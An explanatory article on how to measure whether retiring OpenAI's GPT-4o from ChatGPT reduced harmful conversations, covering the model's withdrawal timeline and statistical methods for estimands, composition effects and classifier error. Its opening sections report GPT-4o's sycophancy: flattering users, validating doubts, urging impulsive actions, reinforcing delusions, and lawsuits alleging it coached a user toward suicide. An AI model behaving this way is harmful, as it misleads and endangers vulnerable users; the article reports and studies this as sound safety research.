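# Measuring whether withdrawing or replacing a chatbot model reduces harmful conversations

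## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the question it raised

Companies that run AI chatbots replace the language models behind them every few months. Sometimes the outgoing model has a reputation for handling vulnerable people badly, and the company or its critics expect harmful conversations to become rarer without it. That expectation is hard to test because the chatbot's users, what they use it for and its safeguards all change along with the model. The most prominent case is GPT-4o, which the US company OpenAI built for its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, brought it back within days for paying customers, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

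### Models, defaults and routing

ChatGPT is a product, and a model is the trained system that writes its replies. A deployed model is one that people outside the company can use. ChatGPT usually offers several at once. Users who don't choose a model get the default, and some users, mostly paying ones, can select another from a menu called the model picker. Many people never use the menu. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) blamed the confusing picker for the many users who stayed on GPT-4o for a year while newer models were available. Changing the default can therefore move far more people to a different model than removing a model from the menu.

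Users may not get a reply from the model they selected, because software automatically sends some messages to a different one, a practice called routing. Developers can also use models without ChatGPT through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send messages to a model and receive its replies. A company can remove a model from its chatbot but keep it in the API, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

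Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. User distress means signs of crisis in the user's messages, such as suicidal thinking, psychosis, mania or harmful dependence on the chatbot. A harmful conversation is one in which the model's replies encourage, worsen or mishandle distress or false belief. Distress alone does not make a conversation harmful, since someone may write about suicidal thoughts and get a sympathetic answer and a crisis line number. A conversation can also be harmful when the user sounds happy and asks for no help. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who has not slept for two nights and says excitedly that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this for play and reinforce the idea by exploring it.

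### From the April update to the retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the model was retired from ChatGPT 641 days later and was the default for the first 451 of those days. OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the first year alone.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the new version not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI initially assessed that several training changes had combined to cause this, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A small trial with live users before the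 launch had not raised concerns. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored an earlier GPT-4o that was still sycophantic, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The version it replaced had lasted less than a week. In that time, some users on X and Reddit asked it absurd questions to see how far the flattery would go, so a count of sycophantic replies from those days would include replies to these tests.

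Shortly before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o had, in rare instances, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. On 7 August, GPT-5 became the default for signed-in users. GPT-5 is a group of models with a router that sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document published with the release, names the fast model as GPT-4o's successor.

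GPT-4o disappeared from each account without notice once GPT-5 arrived, and old GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5. The rollout was gradual, and the router broke for part of the first day, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. In the same post, one day after the launch and amid loud protest, Altman promised that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o. By 12 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*, it was back in the model picker for all paying users, who had lost it for a few days and now had to select it themselves. Free users did not get it back, so for them the replacement was lasting.

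On 15 August OpenAI gave GPT-5 a warmer default personality and reported no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests. It defined sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere", which is much narrower than the behaviour it had described in May. A test based on the narrower definition could miss a model that agrees with a user's delusion without flattering them.

On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. By late September it was testing this safety routing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system worked message by message and that each switch was temporary. A chat started with GPT-4o could therefore contain replies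 from more than one model.

On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to better recognise and respond to distress. It also changed its routing so that sensitive conversations went to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. A GPT-4o user who wrote in acute distress would therefore get an answer from GPT-5 Instant whenever the detector worked. OpenAI had thus already removed GPT-4o from an unknown share of the most worrying exchanges four months before retiring it. The retirement could still affect conversations where the detector missed distress, or where flattery and false beliefs built up slowly and never looked like an emergency.

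OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports figures from live traffic for the October update. They compare the updated GPT-5 with the 15 August version, so they don't measure the effect of removing GPT-4o.

OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January and retired the model on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT configured for a particular purpose.

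The models that replaced GPT-4o were also changing. On 10 February, three days before the retirement, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.2 Instant to make its replies "more measured and grounded in tone", according to its *Model Release Notes*. GPT-5.3 Instant was in service by 3 March. In May, OpenAI introduced another safeguard, for risks of self-harm or harm to others that become clear only over time.

GPT-4o remained available to developers through the API after it was retired from ChatGPT. The API offered chatgpt-4o-latest, which followed the model then running in ChatGPT, and dated snapshots, which are fixed copies. OpenAI's list of API retirements, *Deprecations*, gives a removal date of 17 February 2026 for chatgpt-4o-latest, four days after the retirement in ChatGPT, and 23 October for the original May 2024 snapshot. The August and November 2024 snapshots remain usable in early December 2026,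 but OpenAI gave notice on 14 October that it will shut them down on 14 January 2027. Researchers can therefore test these versions for a few more weeks, but both are older than the model in dispute because, as Wu points out, OpenAI has not issued a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o that people talked to in ChatGPT.

### Why OpenAI retired it

In its January announcement, OpenAI said that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use, and it gave no safety reason. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI explained that it had restored the model in August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had improved personalities and controls over tone.

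The Wall Street Journal reported another motive. According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to push users to safer alternatives. The sources are anonymous, but Altman had already said something similar publicly. In a livestreamed Q&A in October 2025, he described GPT-4o as a model that some users loved and that "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

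Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, a California judge ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits against OpenAI. They involve ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. In a separate suit, a mother alleges that GPT-4o coached her son towards suicide. These allegations concern individual cases, so even if all are true, they cannot establish the rate of harmful conversations before or after the retirement. The same is true of the roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion that one support group has compiled, most of which involve GPT-4o.

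It is not obvious in advance whether withdrawing GPT-4o would reduce harm or increase it. The Journal also interviewed a man who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt, and a former family therapist who feared that its removal could lead to suicides.

### A series of partial changes

GPT-4o left ChatGPT in stages, and the stages affected different people.

| Date | What changed | Who could still use GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
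|---|---|---|
| 24–29 April 2025 | A more sycophantic GPT-4o arrives; OpenAI rolls it back | All users, by default |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default | Accounts that GPT-5 had not yet reached |
| 8–12 August 2025 | GPT-4o returns to the picker | Paying users who selected it |
| Late September 2025 | Tests of safety routing are under way | Paying users, except for some sensitive messages |
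| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant changes and takes over routed messages | As before |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o | Some organisations, inside custom GPTs |
| 3 April 2026 | The exception for organisations ends | Nobody |

The stages affected very different numbers of people. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and the new default reached nearly all of them within days or weeks, though signed-out visitors moved to GPT-5 Instant only on 22 October. The retirement in February affected the 0.1% of users who remained on GPT-4o, which the Journal estimated could still be hundreds of thousands of people. These users were unusual because they paid at least $20 a month and had to select GPT-4o in a submenu for each new chat. What happened to them in February is therefore weak evidence about the free users whom OpenAI had moved to GPT-5 six months earlier.

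As a hypothetical example, suppose that GPT-4o's remaining users were 0.1% of all ChatGPT users and had harmful conversations ten times as often as everyone else. They would then account for about 1% of all harmful conversations on ChatGPT. If the retirement had ended all of their harmful conversations and changed nothing else, the total would have fallen by about 1%, a drop that ordinary weekly variation could easily hide. The benefit to those users could still be large, but a study would have to follow them specifically to detect it.

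In late August, OpenAI made a testable claim that GPT-5 had reduced "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. This figure describes how the models reply once an emergency has arisen. It doesn't measure how many such conversations take place, or whether people who lost GPT-4o continued them elsewhere. The larger question is whether the new default in August, the routing and GPT-5 update in the autumn, or the retirement in February made harmful conversations rarer.

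## What "the effect" means, and how growth and changing use distort it

The effect of withdrawing a model is the difference between how common harmful conversations were afterward and how common they would have been among the same users over the same weeks had the company kept the model. Nobody can observe the second figure, so every study has to use a substitute for it, and a poor substitute makes the result unreliable. The weeks before the withdrawal are the obvious choice, but ChatGPT had fewer users then, and they may have used it for different things.

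### The same users with and without the model

Statisticians define an effect with potential outcomes. Each user has two of them for a given period: what happens if the company withdraws the model and what happens if the company keeps it. Score an outcome as 1 if the user has at least one harmful conversation in that period, and as 0 otherwise. The effect of the withdrawal on that user is then:

*outcome if withdrawn − outcome if kept*

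The effect on a user is −1 if the withdrawal prevents a harmful conversation, +1 if it causes one, and 0 otherwise. Each user has only one of the two outcomes, either with the withdrawal or without it. Researchers can't calculate the effect on an individual without knowing the other outcome, called the counterfactual. They therefore estimate an average, the share of users who would have a harmful conversation if the model were withdrawn minus the share who would have one if it stayed. In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins say such an average requires an outcome, two actions to compare and a well-defined population.

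An average effect can hide benefits to some people and harm to others. Hernán and Robins imagine 20 Greek gods who may or may not receive a heart transplant. Ten would die with the transplant and ten would die without it, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died. Even a perfect randomised experiment would reveal only the two totals, because no god can both have the operation and go without it. Similarly, GPT-4o's retirement could have protected some users and hurt as many others even if it had no average effect.

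The two actions also need precise descriptions. Hernán and Robins warn that an effect is not well defined if an action comes in several versions with different results, such as a transplant by a good surgeon or a bad one. "Withdrawing GPT-4o" is such an action, because it meant a move to the original GPT-5 in August 2025 and to newer models in February 2026. "Had the model stayed" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean GPT-4o with or without safety routing. If routing was already diverting many of the worst messages away from GPT-4o, a study that compares GPT-4o's own replies with its successor's would overstate the benefit of the withdrawal.

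The definition also assumes that a user's outcome does not depend on which model other people have. This may not hold, because users swap prompts and advice online and OpenAI may have changed its other models in response to complaints. It gave GPT-5 a warmer personality eight days after the launch. If the protests over GPT-4o prompted that change, replacing GPT-4o indirectly changed the replies received by people who had never missed it.

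### Four outcomes and the people who leave

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it tries to estimate. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, urge researchers to state it in words that make sense without a statistical model. Medicine has a standard form for this. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on drug trials, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), defines a treatment effect by what would happen to the same patients under different treatments. Drury et al. (2025), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, list five components of an estimand: the population, the treatments, the endpoint (the outcome for each person), the summary measure and the intercurrent events (events after treatment starts, such as stopping or switching treatment).

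A complete estimand for GPT-4o's retirement might cover everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the four weeks before OpenAI announced the retirement. It would be the share of these users who have a harmful conversation with any chatbot in the 12 weeks after the retirement, minus the share who would have had one if GPT-4o had stayed in the menu with safety routing on. The four weeks end at the announcement because the news may have changed who used the model, for example by bringing people back for a last conversation.

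Four outcomes are easy to confuse, and measuring each one answers a different question. The narrowest is the share of conversations in which the model gives a harmful reply. It is the closest to the model's own behaviour, but it also depends on how people divide up their chats. Suppose someone used to have one long conversation each evening that included a harmful reply, and now has four short ones, one of which does. The share has fallen from 100% to 25%, but the user is no better off.

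Measuring the share of each week's active users who have at least one harmful conversation avoids this problem. But it counts a person who has one every day the same as a person who has only one that week, so it would miss a withdrawal that left affected users with fewer harmful conversations a week but not zero.

The total number of people affected depends on how many people use the chatbot and on their risk. Adding up weekly counts can overstate it. If 1.2 million people have a harmful conversation in each of four weeks, the four-week total is 1.2 million if they are the same people every week and 4.8 million if nobody has one in more than one week.

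Health outcomes, such as suicide attempts or hospital admissions for psychosis, matter most and are the hardest for a chatbot company to observe. Reducing harmful conversations will improve these outcomes only if the conversations were damaging users' health and users do not have similar ones elsewhere. Health could even get worse as harmful conversations become rarer, if people lose support that was helping them.

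Some users will cancel their subscription or move to another company's chatbot, and an estimand has to specify how to count them. The FDA guidance offers several options. A "treatment policy" estimand includes everything that happens to people after the withdrawal, whether or not they stay. It is the better guide to the public benefit, but it requires data from outside the company. A "while-on-treatment" estimand follows people only until they leave. The company can estimate it from its own logs, although the guidance advises also reporting when people left.

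Comparing only the users who stayed can show a fall in harmful conversations even when the new model is no better. In an invented example, 1,000 people use a model and 20 of them have a harmful conversation each week. The company withdraws the model, 10 of those 20 leave for a competitor, and the new model's replies are no better. The company now finds 10 affected users among the remaining 990, so the rate has halved from 2% to about 1%. The FDA guidance warns against this kind of comparison because the people who stay under one treatment may differ from those who stay under another. Researchers can soundly study the people who would have stayed in either case, but they have to infer who those people are.

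### The withdrawn model's users and everyone else

The effect on people who were using the withdrawn model can be very different from the effect on all the chatbot's users. If the withdrawal changes nothing for anyone else, a simple formula connects them:

*effect on all users = share of users on the old model × effect on those users*

When only a small share of users are on the old model, the effect barely shows in the overall average. Suppose again that 0.1% of users are on the old model and that their risk is ten times the average. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026, so 0.1% would be about 900,000 people. If 0.15% of all users have a harmful conversation in a given week, the rate among those 900,000 is 1.5%, or 13,500 people. If moving them to a new model cuts their risk to 0.15%, the weekly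 number falls to 1,350.

Their own risk has fallen by 90%, but the number of affected people among all users has fallen by less than 1%, from 1.35 million to about 1.338 million. The overall rate has gone from 0.15% to 0.1487%. A random sample of a million users would contain about 1,500 affected people before the change, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 39, or 2.6%, so the sample would be far too small to detect the fall.

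A ratio and a difference give very different impressions of a rare harm. Hernán and Robins give the example of a treatment that raises a risk from one in a million to three in a million. The risk triples, but only two more people in a million fall ill. They also describe the "number needed to treat", the number of people who must receive a treatment to prevent one case. In the chatbot example, one fewer person has a harmful conversation each week for every 74 people the company moves off the old model. Spread over all 900 million users, the same benefit is one fewer person in 74,000.

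If the overall rate is flat after February 2026, GPT-4o's remaining users could therefore have benefited greatly, not benefited at all, or been harmed. Dilution is a much smaller problem for the August 2025 replacement, which changed the default for nearly everyone, but few users kept the old model and could serve as a comparison.

### More users, and different ones

Growth can make the number of affected people rise while the rate falls. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* multiplied that rate by more than 800 million users to get 1.2 million people. At the same rate, growth to 900 million users would raise the weekly count by 150,000, whatever model people were using.

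Suppose the same starting figures described harmful conversations instead of distress, and a company then withdrew a model. Later, the company has 1 billion users and a rate of 0.13%, so 1.3 million people are affected each week. It can truthfully announce a 13% fall in the rate, even though the number of people affected has risen by 8%. With 25% more users, that number falls only if the rate drops by more than 20%, to below 0.12%.

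Neither percentage measures the effect of the withdrawal. If the company would have reached 1 billion users without it, and the rate would have stayed at 0.15%, then 1.5 million people would have been affected, so the withdrawal spared 200,000 of them. Both assumptions could be wrong, because a popular new model may have attracted some of the extra users, and new users may differ from existing ones.

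The newcomers could even account for the whole fall in the rate. If the rate among the original 800 million users stays at 0.15%, 1.2 million of them are affected. If the rate among the 200 million newcomers is 0.05%, perhaps because they mostly want help with homework and recipes, they add another 100,000. The total is again 1.3 million out of 1 billion, or 0.13%, so the overall rate has fallen by 13% even though nobody's risk has changed.

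Researchers can guard against this by choosing a group of long-standing users before the withdrawal, following them separately from new users, and tracking who leaves. But long-standing users also change with time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, suggests that people may become more comfortable being vulnerable or asking for advice as they get used to it. If so, the rate of harmful conversations in a fixed group could rise steadily with no change in the model, and a helpful withdrawal might only slow the rise. Researchers could remove the effect of experience by comparing people who were in their third month of use before the withdrawal with others who reached their third month after it, but this would not remove differences between early adopters and people who join later.

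### Splitting a change into rates and composition

A composition change is a shift in who uses the chatbot or what they use it for. It can make the overall rate move in the opposite direction from the rate within each group. In the invented example below, the risk falls both among people who come for personal advice and among everyone else, but the overall rate rises.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
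| Personal-advice users, as a share of all users | 10% | 20% |
| Share of them with a harmful conversation in a week | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Other users, as a share of all users | 90% | 80% |
| Share of them with a harmful conversation in a week | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| **Overall rate** | **0.145%** | **0.172%** |

The overall rate is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by group size. Before the change it is 10% of 1.0% plus 90% of 0.05%, or 0.145%. Afterwards it is 20% of 0.7% plus 80% of 0.04%, or 0.172%. The overall rate rises because the riskier group's share has doubled, which outweighs the improvement within both groups.

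Demographers have long had the same trouble with death rates, since a country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a country with worse health. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa proposed a way to divide the difference between two such rates into two parts. Keiding and Clayton's history of these methods, *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), gives her formula, which in words is:

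*change in overall rate = sum over groups of (average share × change in rate) + sum over groups of (change in share × average rate)*

Each average is the mean of the before and after figures. For the rate part, personal-advice users have an average share of 15% and their rate falls by 0.3 percentage points, which contributes −0.045 points. Other users have an average share of 85% and their rate falls by 0.01 points, which contributes −0.0085 points. The rate part is therefore −0.0535 points. For the composition part, the share of personal-advice users rises by 10 points at an average rate of 0.85%, which contributes +0.085 points. The share of other users falls by 10 points at an average rate of 0.045%, which contributes −0.0045 points. The composition part is therefore +0.0805 points. The two parts add up to the observed rise of 0.027 points.

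The rate part equals the difference between two standardised rates, calculated as if both populations had the average composition (Sauerberg, 2026, *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change*). If personal-advice users had made up 15% of users in both periods, the overall rate would have fallen from 0.1925% to 0.139%.

Kitagawa's use of averages is a convention, and other choices divide the change differently. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) describes a common version that weights the change in rates by one population's composition. With the later composition, the rate part of the example is −0.068 points and the composition part is +0.095. With the earlier composition, they are −0.039 and +0.066. All three versions show a fall in the groups' own rates, but a company that wanted to advertise a large improvement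 could pick the one with the largest fall.

Companies usually report percentages, for which a multiplicative version is more natural. Keiding and Clayton describe one that Miettinen proposed in 1972. The observed 0.172% is 28% lower than the 0.24% that the later mix of users would have had at the old rates. That 0.24% is 66% higher than the original 0.145% because the mix of users changed. Multiplying 0.72 by 1.66 gives the overall rise of about 19%.

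The method can handle more than two groups, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends it to any number of factors, so an analyst could account for age, country and subscription as well as use. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo's *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* derives a formula for averages that change continuously, which suits a mix of users that changes slightly each week.

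No such formula can adjust for differences that the groups do not capture. In the example, the rate among personal-advice users fell from 1.0% to 0.7% as the group doubled in size. Perhaps the original members stayed at 1.0% while the new members had lighter problems and a rate of 0.4%, which would average to 0.7%. Most of the apparent improvement would then be a composition change within a category too broad to reveal it. Even with perfect categories, the rate part would include the effects of new safeguards, routing and anything else that changed in the same period.

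### When adjusting for use is a mistake

In the example, the new model looks safer if the mix of users is held constant. This adjustment is right if the growth in personal advice had nothing to do with the model. But if the new model was so warm and attentive that it drew people into confiding in it, the extra personal conversations are part of the replacement's effect, and the adjustment wrongly removes that part.

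The difference is large enough to reverse the conclusion, assuming each group's rate would have stayed the same under the old model. If the share of personal-advice users would have risen to 20% anyway, the old model's overall rate would have been 0.24%, and the new model lowered it by 0.068 percentage points. If the share would have stayed at 10%, the old model's rate would have remained at 0.145%, and the new model raised it by 0.027 percentage points. The two models' overall rates would be equal at a share of about 13%. The table can't be used to determine which case is right, because it doesn't include what people would have used the old model for.

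Researchers may adjust for the causes of a treatment but not for its effects. The statistician Edward Simpson made this point in 1951 with a single table of numbers, as Keiding and Clayton recount. Read as a medical study, the table shows no link between treatment and outcome overall, but a link appears when the patients are split by sex. The split is right because a treatment does not change anyone's sex. Simpson then used the same numbers to describe a pack of cards that a baby had played with, making the red cards and the court cards dirtier than the rest. Colour seems to be related to being a court card among the clean cards and among the dirty ones, but not in the whole pack, which gives the sensible answer.

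The mistake is common even in randomised experiments. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) describes how social scientists distort their results by controlling for something the treatment may have changed, or by using it to drop or select participants. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it compared only users who discussed personal problems after the switch, or only conversations above a certain length, when the new model had affected both what users discussed and how long they talked.

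A safer method is to classify people by what they did before the change. If the new model leads someone who used the chatbot for homework to start confiding in it late at night, they stay in the homework group, and any harmful conversation they have counts towards the new model's effect. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, tested this on 100,000 simulated users over 26 weeks, with a known effect of model quality on how many days people used a chatbot. The method recovered 87% of the true effect when Tribbia fixed each user's mix of tasks from the seven weeks before the first upgrade, but only 62% when the mix could change along with the model. Fixing the mix from three weeks of earlier data instead of seven reduced the figure to 79%, because a shorter record gives a less reliable estimate of what someone usually does.

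The reason for fixing the groups early also applies to harm, but those percentages should not be carried over, because they come from invented data about engagement. Fixing the groups early is harder in surveys, because it means questioning people before the treatment. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that asking people about themselves beforehand may change how they respond to the treatment. A company that uses old logs avoids this problem because it does not have to ask any questions. It still has no earlier record for newcomers, so its estimate will apply only to people who were already using the chatbot.

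### Disclosure, seasons and the news

A chatbot can respond only to distress that people disclose. Signs of vulnerability rose in Claude users' feedback, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable, whether they had become more willing to disclose it, or whether different people were giving feedback. A new model can itself change how much people disclose, which affects counts of distress and counts of harmful conversations differently.

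If 400 of 1,000 people with suicidal thoughts mention them to the old model, and it mishandles 10% of those conversations, 40 conversations are harmful. If 600 of the same 1,000 people mention them to a warmer and safer successor that mishandles 5%, 30 are harmful. Conversations showing distress have risen by half, although harmful ones have fallen by a quarter. If only 200 people mention them to a colder successor that still mishandles 10%, harmful conversations halve from the original 40 to 20. A company that counted only harmful conversations would call the colder model a success, but it replies no better than the old model, and the number of people who get a good reply drops from 360 to 180.

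Other events around the date of a model change can also affect conversations. Tribbia notes that marketing, press coverage and seasonal shifts in demand tend to coincide with the launch of a new model, so a jump on the launch date may be due to any of them. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o during the northern summer, shortly before many students went back to school, and retired it the day before Valentine's Day. On either date, the time of year could plausibly change how many people write about loneliness, relationships or schoolwork. News about lawsuits can also prompt people to ask a chatbot about a reported suicide or test how it replies. A classifier, which labels conversations automatically, may count some of these conversations as signs of distress in the user.

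Comparing February 2026 with February 2025 would remove seasonal patterns. But in February 2025 ChatGPT had fewer users and its default model was still GPT-4o, so the comparison would mix the effect of retiring GPT-4o for the last 0.1% of users with the effect of having replaced it for almost everyone else, along with a year of growth and changing use.

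## Counting rare harmful conversations in live traffic

Comparing two periods requires the rate of harmful conversations in each, but people can't read hundreds of millions of conversations. Companies instead estimate the rate from a sample and use a classifier to review most of it. Harmful conversations are so rare that small errors in sampling or classification can be larger than the effect of withdrawing a model.

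### How a company produces a rate

The company first draws a random sample of conversations from its traffic. This sample contains more conversations from heavy users than from light ones, so it does not directly give the share of users affected. To measure that share, analysts have to sample users and examine everything each of them wrote that week.

Anyone counting harmful conversations also has to decide whose traffic to include. OpenAI's general study of how people use ChatGPT covered only consumer plans, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. It left out under-18s, logged-out visitors, banned accounts and people who had opted out of training. A rate of harmful conversations based on the same accounts would not apply to under-18s.

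Rare events require large samples. *Beyond Simulations* reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with a purpose-built mental health chatbot. In a sample of that size, a sign present in 0.07% of conversations would appear about 14 times, and that count would typically vary by about four by chance. A margin of error of plus or minus 10% would require about 380 cases, or a sample of roughly 550,000 conversations.

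The next requirement is a taxonomy, a written guide that defines each sign and gives examples. Its wording can greatly change the result. The medical information service epocrates describes an assessment that applied two definitions to 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, using the same classifier. When a conversation had to involve an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, 0.21% counted as being about mental health. When any mental health content was enough, 4.90% did, or 23 times as many. A company that tightened its definition in the month it withdrew a model could therefore report a large improvement that came only from the new definition.

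A classifier then applies the taxonomy to the sample, but people can check only a small fraction of its labels by hand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Privacy also limits which conversations people can check. In one study of what people discuss with Claude, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with those of human raters on conversations whose users had opted in to providing data. People who share their chats may write differently from people who don't, so a classifier's accuracy on shared chats may not hold for the rest.

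Finally, the analysts use the hand-checked labels to correct the classifier's count. They should report the result with its unit, period and margin of error, for example "0.07% of weekly users, with a 95% interval from 0.06% to 0.08%".

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of distress among ChatGPT users.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
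|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figures are higher because a single message is enough to count someone for the whole week. The two suicide figures also use different definitions, with a stricter one for users, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. The same person may show signs of both suicidal intent and emotional reliance, so adding the user figures to get 0.37% would overstate the total.

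OpenAI gave no margins of error and did not state which accounts it had sampled. It called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as it refined its taxonomies and methods and as users' behaviour changed. It also said that later measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones. A lower figure in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that distress had become rarer.

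OpenAI does not appear to have updated these estimates. In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Platformer put the number of people with signs of psychosis or mania at 560,000 a week and hoped that new data within a year would show whether changes to the model had reduced the harms. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so the figure of 560,000 is out of date. OpenAI released figures on teenagers in October 2026, and Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reported that fewer than 2% of them used it for more than three hours straight, but this does not measure distress.

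All three rows of the table count distress. To estimate the number of harmful conversations, analysts also need to know how often ChatGPT handles distress badly. OpenAI estimated that in live traffic the share of replies falling short of its guidelines had dropped by 65% for severe mental health symptoms and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not publish the starting levels, so outsiders can't calculate how many people still receive a bad reply. For example, a 65% drop from a hypothetical starting level of 20% would leave 7% of replies falling short, while the same drop from 2% would leave 0.7%.

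### When clinicians disagree

Judging a reply is also harder than spotting explicit distress. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations as desirable or undesirable. They agreed in 71% to 77% of cases.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. A common measure called Cohen's kappa removes it:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

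A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two clinicians agree 74% of the time. If each rates half of the replies undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.48. If each rates 20% undesirable, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa is 0.19. OpenAI described the reliability as fair but did not publish the share of replies rated undesirable, so either value is possible. Agreement across all traffic would be much higher, because clinicians would rarely disagree about ordinary replies such as recipes, but a study of harm has to classify the difficult ones.

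The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers can change the measured rate of harmful replies as much as a new model could. In a hypothetical review of 1,000 difficult replies, two clinicians both object to 200, both accept 540 and split on 260. The rate is 20% if both must object and 46% if one objection is enough. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) recommends that developers preserve disagreement between experts and learn from it instead of merging their ratings into a consensus. A before-and-after comparison could report the rate under both rules for both periods, which would show whether a fall depends on the choice of rule.

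### When most flags are wrong

Three quantities describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of other conversations that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, and compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. When a disease is that rare, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

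In the invented example below, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity labels one million conversations before a model is withdrawn and another million afterwards. The true prevalence of harmful conversations halves from 0.07% to 0.035%.

| Per million conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 700 | 350 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 560 | 280 |
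| Other conversations flagged by mistake | 999 | 1,000 |
| **All flags** | **1,559** | **1,280** |
| Precision | 36% | 22% |

At the start, only about 36% of flags are correct. The classifier wrongly flags just one harmless conversation in a thousand, but harmless conversations are so common that false flags outnumber correct ones. The number of false flags barely changes when harm becomes rarer, so a 50% fall in harmful conversations reduces the total number of flags by only 18%.

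Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978:

*true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Before the withdrawal, the flagged rate is 0.1559%, or 0.001559. Subtracting 0.001 for false flags leaves 0.000559. Dividing that by 0.799 to account for the cases the classifier missed gives 0.0007, or 0.07%. The same calculation gives 0.035% for the later period, so the corrected rates show the full 50% fall.

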